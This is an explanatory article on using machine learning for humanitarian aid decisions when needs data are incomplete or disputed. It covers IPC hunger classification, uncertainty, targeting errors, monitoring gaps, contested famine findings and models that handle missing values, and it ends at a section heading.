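# Machine learning for humanitarian aid decisions when needs data are incomplete or disputed

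## What aid agencies decide and what they do not know

Humanitarian aid is the food, cash, shelter, health care and protection that agencies bring to people caught in wars, disasters and epidemics. UN bodies, governments, the Red Cross and Red Crescent and many non-governmental organisations (NGOs) deliver it. There is almost never enough, so someone has to choose who gets it. Over roughly the past decade, agencies and researchers have begun to support those choices with machine learning, which uses statistical models that learn patterns from past cases and apply them to new ones. Such a model can estimate hunger in a district that no survey team has reached, or rank a million households by likely poverty in a few hours. But its results depend on needs data that are often old, incomplete or contradictory.

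### Four decisions

Aid agencies usually start by choosing areas. An agency with a fixed budget for a country has to divide it among provinces or districts, so it wants to know the number or share of people in need in each. The World Food Programme (WFP), the UN's food aid agency, runs HungerMap Live, a monitoring map that includes estimates for places without recent surveys.

Within an area, the agency then has to choose households. No reliable income records exist for most of the people concerned, so programmes use indirect signs of poverty. Togo's government, for example, used mobile-phone records to choose recipients for its Novissi cash programme.

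Agencies also have to decide when to send aid. Aid that arrives before a flood peaks can prevent losses that later aid can only compensate for, but the money may be wasted if the forecast is wrong. Under anticipatory action, agencies agree on a trigger in advance and release aid when a forecast passes it. The UN's Central Emergency Response Fund (CERF) has released money this way before river floods in Bangladesh.

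Agencies also have to decide where to put shelters, warehouses, clinics and stocks of supplies, and these choices are slow to reverse. Grass, Ortmann and colleagues (2023), in *A machine learning approach to deal with ambiguity in the humanitarian decision-making*, built a model that chooses shelter sites for displaced people in Idleb, in north-western Syria, from two sets of real needs assessments. (A needs assessment is a survey, a set of interviews or an expert analysis that estimates how many people in an area need which kind of aid.)

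These decisions affect one another, and testing a single model will tend to miss this. Even an accurate household formula does not help a poor family if the agency has already excluded their district based on area-level figures.

### Who produces the needs figures

The main reference for hunger is the Integrated Food Security Phase Classification (IPC), a common scale that dates from 2004. A partnership of 15 organisations, including WFP, UNICEF, Oxfam and Save the Children, now maintains it. IPC's *Technical Manual Version 3.1* (2021) sets out the procedure. In each country, a working group of government, UN and NGO experts gathers whatever evidence exists on food consumption, livelihoods, malnutrition and deaths. The group scores the reliability of each item, compares the evidence with a reference table and then debates until it agrees on a phase for each area, typically in a week-long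 workshop. The cycle takes one to three months, excluding planning.

A model trained to predict IPC phases learns to predict the judgements of a group of experts. According to the IPC manual, these analysts commonly face contradictory indicators, the reference table does not settle such cases, and the group sometimes fails to agree. The IPC also collects no primary data, so its classifications can be no sounder than the surveys that others happen to have run.

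The scale has five phases, which FEWS NET's *What is the IPC?* describes in terms of what households can and cannot do:

| Phase | Name | Situation of a household in this phase |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Minimal | Meets essential food and other needs without unusual or unsustainable measures |
| 2 | Stressed | Has just enough food but cannot afford some other essentials without strain |
| 3 | Crisis | Has gaps in food consumption, or avoids them only by using up essential assets or by other crisis measures |
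| 4 | Emergency | Has large food gaps, or limits them only by emergency measures such as liquidating assets |
| 5 | Famine ("Catastrophe" for a single household) | Lacks food to an extreme degree even after exhausting every means of coping |

An area's hunger phase is the most severe one for which at least 20 percent of its people are in that phase or a worse one. For example, a district of 200,000 people might have 46 percent in Phase 1, 30 percent in Phase 2, 15 percent in Phase 3 (Crisis), 8 percent in Phase 4 (Emergency) and 1 percent in Phase 5 (Catastrophe). The district is in Phase 3 because 24 percent of its people are in Phase 3 or worse, but only 9 percent are in Phase 4 or worse. The map shows the whole district in a single colour, although 18,000 of its people are in Phase 4 or 5.

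The rule classifies an area by how severe hunger is there, so it can mislead a reader who wants to know how many people are hungry. Suppose a neighbouring district has a million people, 19 percent of them in Phase 3 or worse. The map would show it in Phase 2, even though it has 190,000 people in crisis, compared with 48,000 in the smaller district. An increase of one percentage point, well within the error of most surveys, would move it to Phase 3.

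Famine has stricter conditions. At least 20 percent of the population must face an extreme lack of food, acute malnutrition must reach 30 percent, and deaths must reach 2 per 10,000 people per day. Households can be in Catastrophe long before an area meets all three, partly because deaths lag behind hunger.

The Famine Early Warning Systems Network (FEWS NET), a US-funded service, uses the same five phases but looks further ahead, publishing projections of the most likely outcome about four and eight months into the future. Its classifications are "IPC-compatible", which means its analysts apply the IPC's methods without waiting for government, UN and NGO experts to agree. This makes FEWS NET faster and more independent, but the two systems can produce different numbers for the same country. When Uganda moved from FEWS NET to IPC classification, the switch alone added 3.3 million people to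 the count in Phase 3, according to *New Global Report on Food Crises, 2026* (2026). A model trained on data from before and after the switch would treat the change in method as a sudden crisis.

UN humanitarian needs overviews cover shelter, water, health, education and protection as well as hunger. Country teams prepare them with OCHA, the UN's humanitarian coordination office. Their headline number is "people in need", the published estimate of how many people in an area require humanitarian assistance. The overviews draw on IPC results and on surveys from groups such as REACH, which interviews households and "key informants" (community leaders, camp managers, shopkeepers) in places where official statistics have broken down.

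Country teams turn the needs overview into a response plan, which targets fewer people than the overview counts as in need and states the cost of helping them. OCHA combines the plans into an annual global appeal, the Global Humanitarian Overview, and donor governments decide what to fund. None of these figures determines how much money a crisis receives. CERF, which can move faster than most donors, uses a framework to compare crises. OCHA's *CERF Prioritization and Decision-Making* (2023) explains that the framework's outputs inform the UN relief chief's decision but do not automatically convert into allocations.

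Even a famine declaration, the gravest classification, may not bring in more money. Many aid workers believe it does because funding for Somalia rose after the 2011 declaration, but *Famine declarations and warnings*, a Tufts University analysis that includes the series of warnings for South Sudan between 2015 and 2018, finds no such relationship in the evidence since. A better needs estimate can therefore improve an allocation only if someone with a budget is prepared to act on it.

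### Four kinds of uncertainty

Aid agencies face different kinds of uncertainty, and a step that reduces one kind may do nothing for another. A single error bar from a model hides these differences.

Aleatoric uncertainty comes from variation in need among cases that look identical in the data. For example, two families of five may live in the same village, each in a two-room house with a tin roof. One has a daughter abroad who sends money every month, and the other has nobody to send any. If the dataset holds only housing, location and family size, any model will give both families the same estimate of need, however many similar families it was trained on. To distinguish them, someone has to collect a different kind of information, for instance by visiting the families.

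Epistemic uncertainty comes from too little data or a poor model, and more information could reduce it. A model trained on surveys from ten lowland farming districts will produce an estimate for a mountain district of herders, but its training data include almost nothing like that district. A few hundred interviews there would greatly reduce the uncertainty.

Ambiguity is uncertainty about the probabilities themselves, and it arises when relevant information is missing or sources disagree. Grass and colleagues cite a subdistrict in Syria where estimates of the share of people displaced range from 15 to 74 percent, depending on the source. If 100,000 people live there, a planner must prepare for 15,000 displaced people or for 74,000, with no sound basis for judging how likely either is. The sources may all have worked in good faith but used different informants, assumptions and ways of cleaning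 the answers. Averaging the two extremes gives 44.5 percent, which neither source supports.

Grass and colleagues point out that "ambiguity" in the machine learning literature often refers to inaccurate data, which presupposes a true value. They do not make this assumption, since the true number of displaced people in the subdistrict may be unknowable. (This does not quite fit the definition they borrow, in which the missing information "could be known". Perhaps the best reading is that a team with safe access and enough time could have counted the displaced in a given week, but nobody did and the people have since moved.) The difference affects the choice of method, because techniques for correcting faulty data generally need some trusted cases to check against, and in a war zone there may be none.

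In an open dispute over facts, a party with a stake in the answer rejects the finding or the people who made it. Sudan's government suspended its participation in the IPC in December 2024, shortly before the IPC published findings that famine was spreading in the country. More interviews might strengthen the case for one side, but a government that denies the analysts' standing to judge will not accept their finding because the confidence interval is narrower. An agency facing such a dispute needs a defensible procedure for acting before it is resolved.

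Real cases mix all of these. A useful test is to ask what would reduce the uncertainty: more data of the same kind, a different kind of data, an explanation of why the sources differ, or an arbiter the parties accept.

### Missing people in need and selecting others

Uncertainty about need leads to two kinds of error when agencies select aid recipients. Exclusion error is the share of people who should receive aid but are not selected. Inclusion error is the share of selected people who do not meet the criterion of need.

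Suppose a village has 1,000 households, of which 300 are in need, and a programme has money for 300. Its model picks 300 households, and 180 of those are in need. The programme misses the other 120 households in need, so its exclusion error is 120/300, or 40 percent. It also gives 120 of its 300 places to households that are not in need, so its inclusion error is 40 percent too. A lottery would on average reach 90 of the households in need, and both errors would average 70 percent.

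The two errors are equal here only because the number of places equals the number of households in need. If N households are in need, K places are available and C of those places go to households in need, exclusion error is (N − C)/N and inclusion error is (K − C)/K. When K = N, each household wrongly left out corresponds to one wrongly let in. If a budget cut reduces the places to 200 and 140 of them go to households in need, exclusion error rises to 160/300, or 53 percent, while inclusion error falls to 60/200, or 30 percent. An agency that reported only inclusion error could present the cut as an improvement in targeting.

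With 200 places, even a perfect model would leave out 100 of the 300 households in need, an exclusion error of 33 percent. Only more money can reduce the error below that. All these calculations also assume that somebody knows which households are in need, so if the needs data are in doubt, the measured error is too.

### Need and funding in late 2026

On 7 December 2026 the UN appealed for $37 billion for humanitarian aid in 2027. OCHA estimates that 234 million people need emergency assistance, but the appeal aims to reach only 148 million, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN appeals for $37 bln for humanitarian aid in 2027* (2026). If all 234 million should receive aid, the exclusion error would be 37 percent even with full funding and flawless targeting.

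The year before, Humanitarian Action's *Global Humanitarian Overview 2026* (2025) listed 239 million people in need, 135 million targeted and a request for $33 billion. Within that request, the UN prioritised 87 million people and $23 billion, in effect a plan in case the full amount was not funded. OCHA's *Global Humanitarian Overview 2025* (2024) had listed 305 million people in need and a request for $47 billion.

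The method of counting people in need changed after the 2025 edition, according to the Norwegian Refugee Council's *Millions in need will not get aid unless global solidarity revived*, so the drop from 305 million to 234 million should not be read as 71 million people recovering. Concern Worldwide's *UN humanitarian overview reveals millions of people at risk* attributes harsher "boundary-setting" to the funding cuts. Hunger figures show no comparable fall. The annual Global Report on Food Crises counted 266 million people in acute food insecurity in 2025, or 22.9 percent of the population it covered, according to PreventionWeb's *2026 Global report on food crises* (2026). That is more than the 234 million people the UN counted as needing aid of any kind, but the two exercises cover different countries and define need differently, so one count cannot be used to correct the other.

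Humanitarian funding fell most steeply in 2025. By early December the UN had received $12 billion, the lowest sum in a decade, its relief chief Tom Fletcher told reporters in remarks published by Third World Network. That was about a quarter of the original request. Germany had cut its humanitarian budget by 53 percent, and Britain had announced that it would cut aid spending from 0.5 to 0.3 percent of national income by 2027.

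Reports disagree on how far funding recovered in 2026. Hürriyet Daily News reported that the 2026 appeal was 45 percent funded, while Reuters' *UN raises 2027 aid appeal to $37 billion* (2026), published the same day, put the figure at about 71 percent. Different denominators could explain much of the gap, since 45 percent of $33 billion is $14.9 billion, which is 65 percent of the $23 billion core request. Either way, the total is above the previous year's $12 billion and well below what the UN asked for. Some agencies are much worse off than the average. Al-Monitor's *UN refugee agency seeks $7.1 bn in 2027* (2026) reported that the agency had raised $2.9 billion of the $8.5 billion it sought for 2026 and had lowered its request for 2027 to $7.1 billion.

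Aid reached 95 million people under the 2026 appeal, but 31 million people with severe needs received none. OCHA attributed this to underfunding and lack of access (Global Issues, *Humanitarians seek $37 billion for aid operations in 2027*, 2026). The same funding cuts have reduced the surveys that agencies use to find people with severe needs.

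## Examining the needs data before building a model

Needs assessments usually reach a modelling team as a table with one row per district and date, columns of features such as rainfall and food prices, and a label, often the IPC phase. Before fitting a model, the team has to find out whom the data cover, who is missing and why, how analysts arrived at the label, whether anyone disputes it, and which population total they used to convert percentages into numbers of people. Mistakes at this stage do not show up as bad test scores, because the team tests the model against the same table.

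### Who is in the data

The *Global Report on Food Crises 2026*, which the UN's agriculture and food aid agencies (FAO and WFP) compile with partners, selected 65 countries and territories and had usable hunger data for 47, the fewest in ten years. Eight of the other 18 lacked usable national data: Burkina Faso, Cuba, Eritrea, Ethiopia, Libya, Moldova, the Republic of the Congo and Venezuela. The remaining ten lacked usable data only on displaced people. In Angola, Benin and Togo, for example, analysts had data on residents but nothing usable on refugees, so a dataset can include a country but omit everyone in its camps.

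FAO and WFP attribute the gaps to difficulty getting permission to collect or share data, lack of money, and the low priority some countries give to data collection. They also accept only estimates based on consensus, so a country can drop out of the global count because its government and the analysts disagree, even if a survey took place.

These gaps distort trends. The global count of people in crisis fell from 296 million in 2024 to 266 million in 2025, but the share of the analysed population in crisis rose slightly, from 22.7 to 22.9 percent. Five of the 18 populations had estimates the year before, totalling more than 27 million people in crisis. Without those 27 million, the 2024 count would be 269 million, so the missing data can account for nearly all of the apparent improvement. Yemen's Sana'a-controlled areas had IPC figures again in 2025 after a two-year gap, and their return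 will also distort the trend, just as Uganda's change of method did, unless someone marks the gap.

Many countries that stay in the dataset now have thinner data. WFP conducted 800,000 survey interviews in 2025, down from 1.1 million in 2024. The Center for Global Development's *The Coming Humanitarian Data Drought* (2026), co-written by WFP's head of food security analysis, describes how WFP teams cut household survey rounds from two a year to one, shrank samples and merged areas. In Sudan, fewer than half of the child malnutrition surveys planned for 2025 took place. In West and Central Africa, only two of 18 countries had new primary data to support the March 2026 round of hunger analysis, according to the World Bank's *Global food security monitoring goes dark* (2026). A Phase 3 label from 2026 may rest on much weaker evidence than one from 2022, and the team can tell only if it also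 stores the survey date and sample size.

FEWS NET used to be an obvious second source, but its record has gaps too. The US freeze on foreign aid took it offline from January to June 2025, which disrupted two of the year's three assessment cycles and left the World Bank with only one for its preliminary 2025 estimate. FEWS NET has not reported on Gaza since autumn 2025. In August 2026 it also stopped covering Afghanistan, Somalia and Yemen, according to NPR's *Whatever happened to the U.S. famine alert system that Trump shut down* (2026). The State Department told NPR that coverage had always varied with need, policy priorities, access and cost. Jeremy Konyndyk, a former senior US aid official who now runs Refugees International, suspects the administration did not want its own system to document the effects of its aid cuts in those countries. On 31 August the department said reporting on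 all three would resume in September.

Conditions in Somalia had not improved before the halt. FEWS NET's last report before it, *Multiple areas across the south face a risk of Famine* (2026), projected that needs would peak at 6.0 to 6.99 million people late in the year and described a credible risk of famine if flooding was extreme. Code that fills missing months with zeros, or carries forward the last mild reading, would have hidden this. The IPC still reported on Somalia, but modellers could no longer compare its findings with FEWS NET's. The IPC's *SOMALIA* (2026), published in September, also warned of famine, and in November the IPC reported that the risk in the Baidoa area was receding.

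Published figures for the number of people outside monitoring altogether differ widely, mainly because they measure different things. *Statement From Dr. Rajiv J. Shah, President of The Rockefeller Foundation* (2026) counts the people affected by the August halt, while the Centre for Humanitarian Data's *The State of Open Humanitarian Data 2026* (2026) counts datasets.

| Figure | What it counts | Source |
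|---|---|---|
| 18 of 65 (28 percent) | Countries, territories and displaced populations without a usable estimate for 2025 | FAO and WFP |
| 44 million of 335 million (13 percent) | People in crisis-affected areas in 2025 who live in countries without usable data | World Bank |
| 32 percent | Crisis data missing or out of date across 22 aid operations | Centre for Humanitarian Data |
| 38.1 million | People expected to face crisis in the three countries FEWS NET stopped covering | Shah |

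The World Bank also writes that "nearly one in three" people in crisis-affected areas worldwide were outside official monitoring. It gives no calculation for this, and its own figures yield 13 percent. The 13 percent figure is the better measure of the share of people, but it is an estimate rather than a head count, because the World Bank produces its preliminary estimates with a model that uses IMF growth and inflation forecasts. Shah's 38.1 million people lost one source of information, and in Somalia at least they still had another. The number of datasets can also rise while coverage falls. The Centre for Humanitarian Data's *Changes to data availability on HDX in 2025* records a 14 percent rise in the availability of food security data on its platform, in a year when the number of countries with usable hunger estimates fell.

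### Why the gaps are not random

Most methods for filling gaps assume that data are "missing at random". This means that among cases with the same observed features, the chance that a value is missing does not depend on the value itself. If Y is the level of need in a district, X its observed features and R = 1 means that a survey took place, the assumption is:

P(R = 1 | X, Y) = P(R = 1 | X)

When similar districts have similar needs whether or not they were surveyed, a model can learn from the surveyed districts and fill in the others. Conflict tends to break this assumption because the same fighting that keeps survey teams out also makes people hungry. FEWS NET describes how violence has made much of southern and central Somalia inaccessible to aid workers while disrupting harvests, trade and the movement of herds. Denied access can break the assumption more directly, since an authority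 that expects an embarrassing result has a reason to refuse the survey. The pattern also appears between countries. Food Security Portal's *Measuring the state of global food insecurity* (2026) notes that low-income and crisis-affected countries are the least likely to run the surveys needed to track hunger.

In a hypothetical region, 100 districts have similar rainfall, prices and satellite images. Teams survey 60 of them and find 12 in crisis, or 20 percent. Fighting keeps the teams out of the other 40, of which 24 are in crisis. A model that treats the gaps as random will predict that 20 percent of those 40, or 8 districts, are in crisis. Its total will be 20, when the actual total is 36. Cross-validation on the 60 surveyed districts will not reveal the error, because it doesn't test the model on the other 40.

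Adding a feature for conflict helps only if some districts with heavy fighting have surveys. If none do, the model has to extrapolate from quieter places, and the data can't show whether the extrapolation is right. The team can instead work out how much its answer depends on what it assumes about the missing districts. With no assumption, the number of districts in crisis could be anywhere from 12, if none of the 40 missing districts are in crisis, to 52, if all of them are. To narrow that range, the team has to judge how much worse the missing districts are. If the odds of crisis there are double those in surveyed districts, one third of the 40 are in crisis and the total is about 25. If the odds are six times as high, the total is 36. Someone who knows the area may know which is more plausible, and the team can publish both results.

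Areas with missing data are not always the worst off. WFP has stopped monitoring some areas because its staff thought them less vulnerable, according to the Center for Global Development. A correction that assumes all missing districts are hungrier would overstate need there. The dataset should record the reason for each gap (fighting, refusal, lack of money, low priority), and the team should treat each reason separately. Models and satellite images can narrow some gaps, but the International Food Policy Research Institute's *When crises disappear from view* (2026) stresses that reliable decisions still depend on regular household data.

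### How analysts arrive at the label

An IPC phase is a working group's judgment, reached by debating conflicting indicators, but in a spreadsheet it looks like a measurement. One indicator scores the variety of food a household eats, another records experiences of hunger, and others count coping measures such as skipping meals or selling assets. For the same district in the same week, these indicators can imply very different shares of people in crisis.

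Many donors believe that working groups respond to this doubt by choosing higher figures. More people in Phase 3 can mean more money for a country, the meetings are closed, and the agencies that attend have programmes to fund. In 2021 the IPC asked outside researchers to evaluate its system, according to the University of Illinois. The researchers interviewed 21 people who knew the system well, including IPC staff and donors, and their common worry was that the figures were inflated. One former working group member thought the process "probably" overestimated the number of people. No interviewee suggested that the IPC was too cautious in Phases 3 and 4.

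*Global Estimates Systematically Undercount Acute Hunger* (Michelson, Lentz, Baylis and Kim, 2025, *Nature Food*) found evidence that assessments undercount need rather than inflate it. The study analysed 9,394 area assessments from 33 countries between 2017 and 2023, covering 917 million people. It began with the 20 percent threshold between Phases 2 and 3. Most working groups round to the nearest 5 percent, so 15 percent is the highest figure that keeps an area in Phase 2. If groups were inflating need to attract money, an unusual number of areas would be at or just above 20 percent.

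To estimate how many assessments there would be at each percentage without a threshold, the researchers fitted a smooth curve to the actual counts, leaving out each value near the 20 percent threshold in turn. They found 46 percent more assessments at 15 percent than the curve predicted, 15 percent fewer at 25 percent, and 19 percent fewer at 30 percent. The 3 percent shortfall at 20 percent was not statistically significant. The method assumes that true hunger rates, pooled over thousands of areas, have no natural jump at 20 percent, which seems reasonable.

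An excess of 46 percent means that 146 areas were recorded at 15 percent for every 100 expected, so the excess is about 32 percent of the areas recorded at that figure. The manuscript at one point misinterprets the 46 percent as the share of Phase 2 areas that probably belong in Phase 3 or above, but Phase 2 also includes areas with figures lower than 15 percent. The bunching does not prove that anyone deliberately altered the numbers, because a group that has already settled on Phase 2 has to record a figure below 20 percent to match.

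To estimate the undercount, Michelson and colleagues used 1,849 assessments from 15 countries for which they had the indicators that the working groups had seen. They took the share of people in Phase 3 or worse that each indicator implied, averaged these shares with equal weights and multiplied by the population. This gave 293.1 million people, against 226.9 million in the official assessments. The difference of 66.2 million is 29 percent of the official figure and 23 percent of the higher one. The finding that the IPC misses "one in five" comes from the second percentage. Both totals add up repeated rounds of assessment and so count some populations more than once, which means neither is the number of hungry people at any one time. Using the most severe indicator in each area instead of the average gives 488.2 million, which the researchers treat as an upper bound.

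The 293.1 million figure depends on the assumption that a plain average of the indicators comes close to the truth. The IPC trains its analysts not to average, because an indicator can mean different things in different places. Eating wild foods, for example, is a sign of distress in some areas and ordinary in others. The result held when the researchers dropped each indicator in turn, which rules out one bad indicator as the cause but not several that are all too high in the same place. Working groups may also have accounted for food aid that was on its way. In Afghanistan, the one country with enough data to check, aid explained little of the gap, and the effect was only weakly significant. Applying the result to the IPC as a whole also requires assuming that the 1,849 assessments resemble the rest. They do on most measures, but they come from areas with more conflict.

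The evidence is therefore fairly strong that the IPC does not inflate its figures on average, but much weaker on how many people it misses. Individual countries may still overcount, and the official figure was the higher of the two in one of the 15 countries. The researchers suggest that analysts may cause the undercount by lowering their estimates to avoid being accused of exaggeration.

The undercount was larger in areas where the indicators diverged more, and it disappeared for Phase 4 and above. The label errors are therefore concentrated where the evidence is mixed, and collecting more training labels from the same process will not average them out.

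Suppose that 40 of 100 districts are in crisis, but working groups label only 30 of them correctly and place the other 10 just below the crisis threshold. A model that reproduces these labels perfectly will score 100 percent on every test against them, yet it misses 10 of the 40 crises, an exclusion error of 25 percent. A second model detects signs of distress in those 10 districts and flags all 40. It makes no errors, but when it is tested against the labels, 10 of its flags count as false alarms and its precision (the share of flagged districts that the labels confirm) is 75 percent. A team that chooses by test score will therefore pick the first model, even though the second is more accurate.

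The team can limit the damage by keeping the recorded percentage as well as the phase, and by storing the underlying indicators when the country that owns them agrees to share them. It can then flag districts at 15 percent with widely scattered indicators as doubtful, and test its model with those districts labelled each way. In the example, changing the 10 contested labels would raise the rival model's precision from 75 to 100 percent, which at least shows that the ranking of the two models depends on those labels.

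Labels that come from forecasts need separate treatment because a warning of crisis may bring aid that prevents the crisis, and the record will then show a false alarm. Michelson told UC Santa Barbara about such forecasts that "if they're correct and effective, they're always wrong". If a team mixes forecasts with assessments of current conditions, or trains on outcomes without recording what aid arrived, the model will learn to treat districts where aid prevented a crisis as if they had never been at risk.

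### Who disputes the famine findings

In 2025 the IPC confirmed famine in parts of both Gaza and Sudan, the first time it had done so in two places in one year. Governments contested both findings, and the disputes show how much a Phase 5 label depends on judgement.

When analysts suspect famine, the IPC calls in its Famine Review Committee, a small panel of independent experts. The committee can confirm famine on "reasonable evidence" if data show that an area has crossed two of the three thresholds (for lack of food, malnutrition and deaths) and the experts judge that it has probably crossed the third. It did this in August 2025 for Gaza Governorate, which includes Gaza City. Health workers had assessed malnutrition by measuring children's upper arms, a method for which the threshold is 15 percent of children. The more familiar 30 percent threshold applies to surveys that compare weight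 with height, which were not feasible at the time. Death records were too incomplete to use directly, so the committee inferred that mortality had also crossed its threshold.

Israel rejected the finding. COGAT, the defence ministry body that handles civilian affairs in Gaza, accused the IPC of lowering the malnutrition threshold to get the result it wanted. It also said the IPC had selected from partial data and relied on telephone surveys and sources linked to Hamas. Other critics pointed out that recorded deaths from malnutrition were far below the famine rate, which in an area of 500,000 people would be 100 deaths a day from all non-violent causes. The IPC replied that the threshold, which was based on arm measurements, had long been part of its rules and that it had used the measure elsewhere. Its defenders added that a collapsed health system does not record most deaths that happen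 at home.

The criticism of the threshold is the weakest of these, because 15 and 30 percent apply to different measurements. The inference about deaths is the part of the finding most open to challenge. It may well be right, but it is a judgement, so modellers should not treat it as a count.

In August 2024, after reviewing an analysis by FEWS NET, the committee confirmed famine in Zamzam, a camp for displaced people in North Darfur, Sudan. It added other camps and part of the Nuba Mountains that December, and the towns of El Fasher and Kadugli in November 2025. The government denied that there was famine. When it withdrew from the IPC system, it complained of unreliable reports that undermined the country's sovereignty. It said the analysis lacked up-to-date malnutrition data and ignored a good harvest, and it doubted that anyone could collect sound data in areas held by its enemy, the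 Rapid Support Forces. The analysts argued that fighting and restrictions on access had prevented fuller surveys, and that many more people would die before such surveys could be done.

Both governments had an interest in the answer, but their technical objections could still be right. Michelle Jurkovich, who studies food aid policy at the University of Massachusetts Boston, told NPR that monitoring systems lose their credibility if governments can influence them, including by deciding where data may be collected. Monitoring systems also lose credibility if a donor can stop the reports on a country.

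A modelling team cannot settle such a dispute, but it can report it. The team can also check some of the objections, such as whether a sample was partial or a harvest estimate was out of date. The table should show the evidence level of each classification, who endorsed it and who rejected it, and the team should report whether its results change when it leaves out the contested labels. Averaging the two sides does not help here, just as it did not help with the displacement estimates in Syria.

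### The population total behind the figures

Working groups estimate percentages, which are multiplied by a population total to get the number of people in need. An error in the total therefore causes a proportional error in that number. In the study by Michelson and colleagues, areas recorded at 15 percent had about 380,000 people on average, so rounding by 5 percentage points adds or removes 19,000 people from the number counted as in crisis. In such an area, a population figure that is 25 percent too high adds 14,250 people to the correct count of 57,000 but does not change the area's phase.

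Displacement makes such errors common. Suppose two districts each have a recorded population of 100,000, but 40,000 people have moved from the first to the second since the last count. If 30 percent of each district's current residents are in crisis, estimates based on the recorded populations will put 30,000 people in need in each district, when the true figures are 18,000 and 42,000. The total of 60,000 is correct, so checking it against national figures won't reveal the error. But an agency that divides its aid equally between the districts will send the first more than twice as much per person in need as the second.

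Population totals can also be older than the hunger data they are used with. FEWS NET's June 2026 report on Somalia put the number of displaced people at 3.3 million, a fifth of the population, as of January 2025. The same report counted 536,390 people displaced by drought in the first half of 2026. Some of them may have been displaced before, so adding the two numbers could count some people twice. Revisions can also change figures for past years. Gustafson and Vos (2025) note that the global hunger figure for 2020 changed after "flowminder updates" to the Afghan analysis. Flowminder is an organisation that uses mobile-phone data to estimate where people are, so the change presumably concerned the population base. A team that downloaded the series before the revision would have different labels from one that downloaded it afterwards.

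The simplest precaution is to store shares and population totals in separate columns, with a source and date for each, and to have the model predict shares. The team can then multiply the predicted shares by two or three competing population estimates and see whether the districts' ranking changes.

A famine finding can depend on the population estimate. In December 2024, FEWS NET warned of famine in North Gaza Governorate, based on an estimate that 65,000 to 75,000 people remained there. The US ambassador to Israel, Jack Lew, publicly objected that the number was between 7,000 and 15,000, and FEWS NET withdrew the alert. A smaller population does not make famine less likely, even though there are fewer people to feed. If clinics recorded five non-violent deaths a day, the daily rate would be 0.7 per 10,000 in a population of 70,000, below the famine threshold of 2, but 5 per 10,000 in a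 population of 10,000, above the threshold.

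## Estimating need where no recent assessment exists

Even if no survey team has reached a district for a year, an agency can often find out how much rain fell there, what food costs in nearby markets and how many battles took place. An area-level model learns from assessed districts how these conditions relate to hunger, then estimates hunger in the rest. Modellers call an estimate of present conditions a nowcast and an estimate of later conditions a forecast.

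The main example is *Predicting acute food crises and discovering actionable drivers with causal machine learning* (2026), by Machefer, Ronco and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre and its partners. They assembled monthly records from 2007 to 2024 for districts and provinces in the 80 countries with data on rainfall, conflict and other drivers of hunger. They trained models on two sets of labels, one from FEWS NET and one from the IPC and its West African counterpart, the Cadre Harmonisé. Only 28 of the countries have FEWS NET labels and 49 have IPC labels. These labels are also sparse, with 81 percent of monthly values missing for FEWS NET and 87 percent for the IPC.

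### Choosing the outcome and the lead time

The team must first turn the five phases into an outcome a model can predict. Machefer and colleagues tried three yes-or-no outcomes: whether an area would be in Phase 3 or worse (crisis), whether it would be in Phase 4 or worse (emergency), and whether it would enter a crisis or an existing crisis would worsen (escalation).

The lead time is the gap between the latest information the model may use and the month it predicts. A three-month forecast for September may use only information available in June. Machefer and colleagues tested lead times of three, six and nine months and found that accuracy hardly fell as the lead time grew. This is limited evidence of forecasting skill, because many districts stay in the same phase for years and are about as easy to forecast nine months ahead as three.

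### Joining the data

Each row of the table describes one area in one month, but few sources come in that form. Machefer and colleagues converted them as follows:

| Data | Original form | What goes into the row |
|---|---|---|
| Conflict | Dated, located events from two databases, ACLED and UCDP | Events and deaths in the area that month |
| Food prices | Monthly market estimates for 36 countries | Average of the area's markets, or the national average if it has none |
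| Rainfall, soil moisture, vegetation | Satellite and weather data every ten days | Weighted average over the past year |
| Displacement | Mostly yearly national totals | The same national figure for every area |
| Economic growth | Yearly national figures | The figure from two years earlier, because newer ones are often not yet out |

The rainfall average gives more weight to recent weeks and to the growing season. If r is the rainfall in a ten-day period, a is the share of cropland normally active at that time of year, and k counts the periods back from the forecast date, the average is:

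Σ aₖdₖrₖ / Σ aₖdₖ, where dₖ = (36 − k)/36 and k runs from 0 to 35

Suppose a dry spell struck four months ago (k = 12), when 90 percent of the cropland was active. Its weight is 0.9 × 24/36 = 0.6. A dry spell ten days ago, with only 5 percent of the cropland active, has a weight of about 0.05. A simple total for the last three months would include only the second dry spell, which did almost no harm.

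If a conflict database covers a country and records no event in a district, zero is a reasonable entry. Machefer and colleagues therefore filled gaps in the ACLED conflict data with zeros only from the date ACLED's coverage of each country began. But they also entered zero for missing yearly displacement figures, so their data do not distinguish a country where nobody counted displaced people from one that had none.

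Filling gaps can also let information from the future into the training data. If a market has prices for March and July but not May, a straight line between the two gives a plausible value for May, but it uses the July price, which a forecaster working in May would not have had. Machefer and colleagues filled such gaps across the whole dataset before splitting it by date. They acknowledge the leak and expect it to be minor because the gaps were short and prices move smoothly. A team building an operational system should repeat the gap-filling within each training period, using only earlier values.

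### Models that accept missing values

Many standard models cannot use rows with missing values, and deleting those rows can remove whole countries. With IPC labels, a typical training set of complete rows had 9,581 records from 14 countries. When Machefer and colleagues included rows with up to 20 percent of their features missing, the set grew to 30,050 records from 28 countries. The share of rows in crisis rose from 30 to 42 percent, so the complete rows were not representative of the rest.

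They used two methods that accept missing values directly. The first is a form of gradient-boosted trees, which they call HistXGBoost. A decision tree splits the data with a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether food prices are unusually high. Boosting builds hundreds of small trees in sequence and fits each one to the errors left by the earlier trees. When a tree splits on a feature, the algorithm tries putting the rows missing that feature on each side and keeps whichever gives the smaller error.

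Suppose a decision tree splits 100 districts by food price. Prices are high in 20 districts, 15 of them in crisis, and normal in 60, 9 of them in crisis. The other 20 have no price data, and 12 of them are in crisis. If each branch predicts the share of its districts in crisis, the squared error of a branch with n districts and a crisis share of p is n × p × (1 − p). Grouping the districts without price data with the high-price districts gives a total error of 16.4, compared with 19.2 for grouping them with the normal-price districts. The tree will therefore treat a missing price like a high price.

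TabPFN, the second method, is a transformer, the type of neural network behind language models. Its developers trained it in advance on millions of artificial tables, some with gaps. A user gives it the labelled rows together with the rows to predict, and it returns probabilities without further training. It replaces each missing entry with a placeholder and marks it as missing, so the fact that a value is missing can influence the prediction.

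Both methods rely on what a missing price has tended to mean in the past, and neither recovers the price itself. They help only as long as prices keep going missing for the same reason. For example, if prices used to go missing because fighting had closed the markets, the model will treat a gap as a sign of danger. It will then raise false alarms in calm districts where prices are missing because a donor has stopped paying for price monitoring. This is a practical concern because monitoring budgets are shrinking.

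### Testing on later months against a forecast of no change

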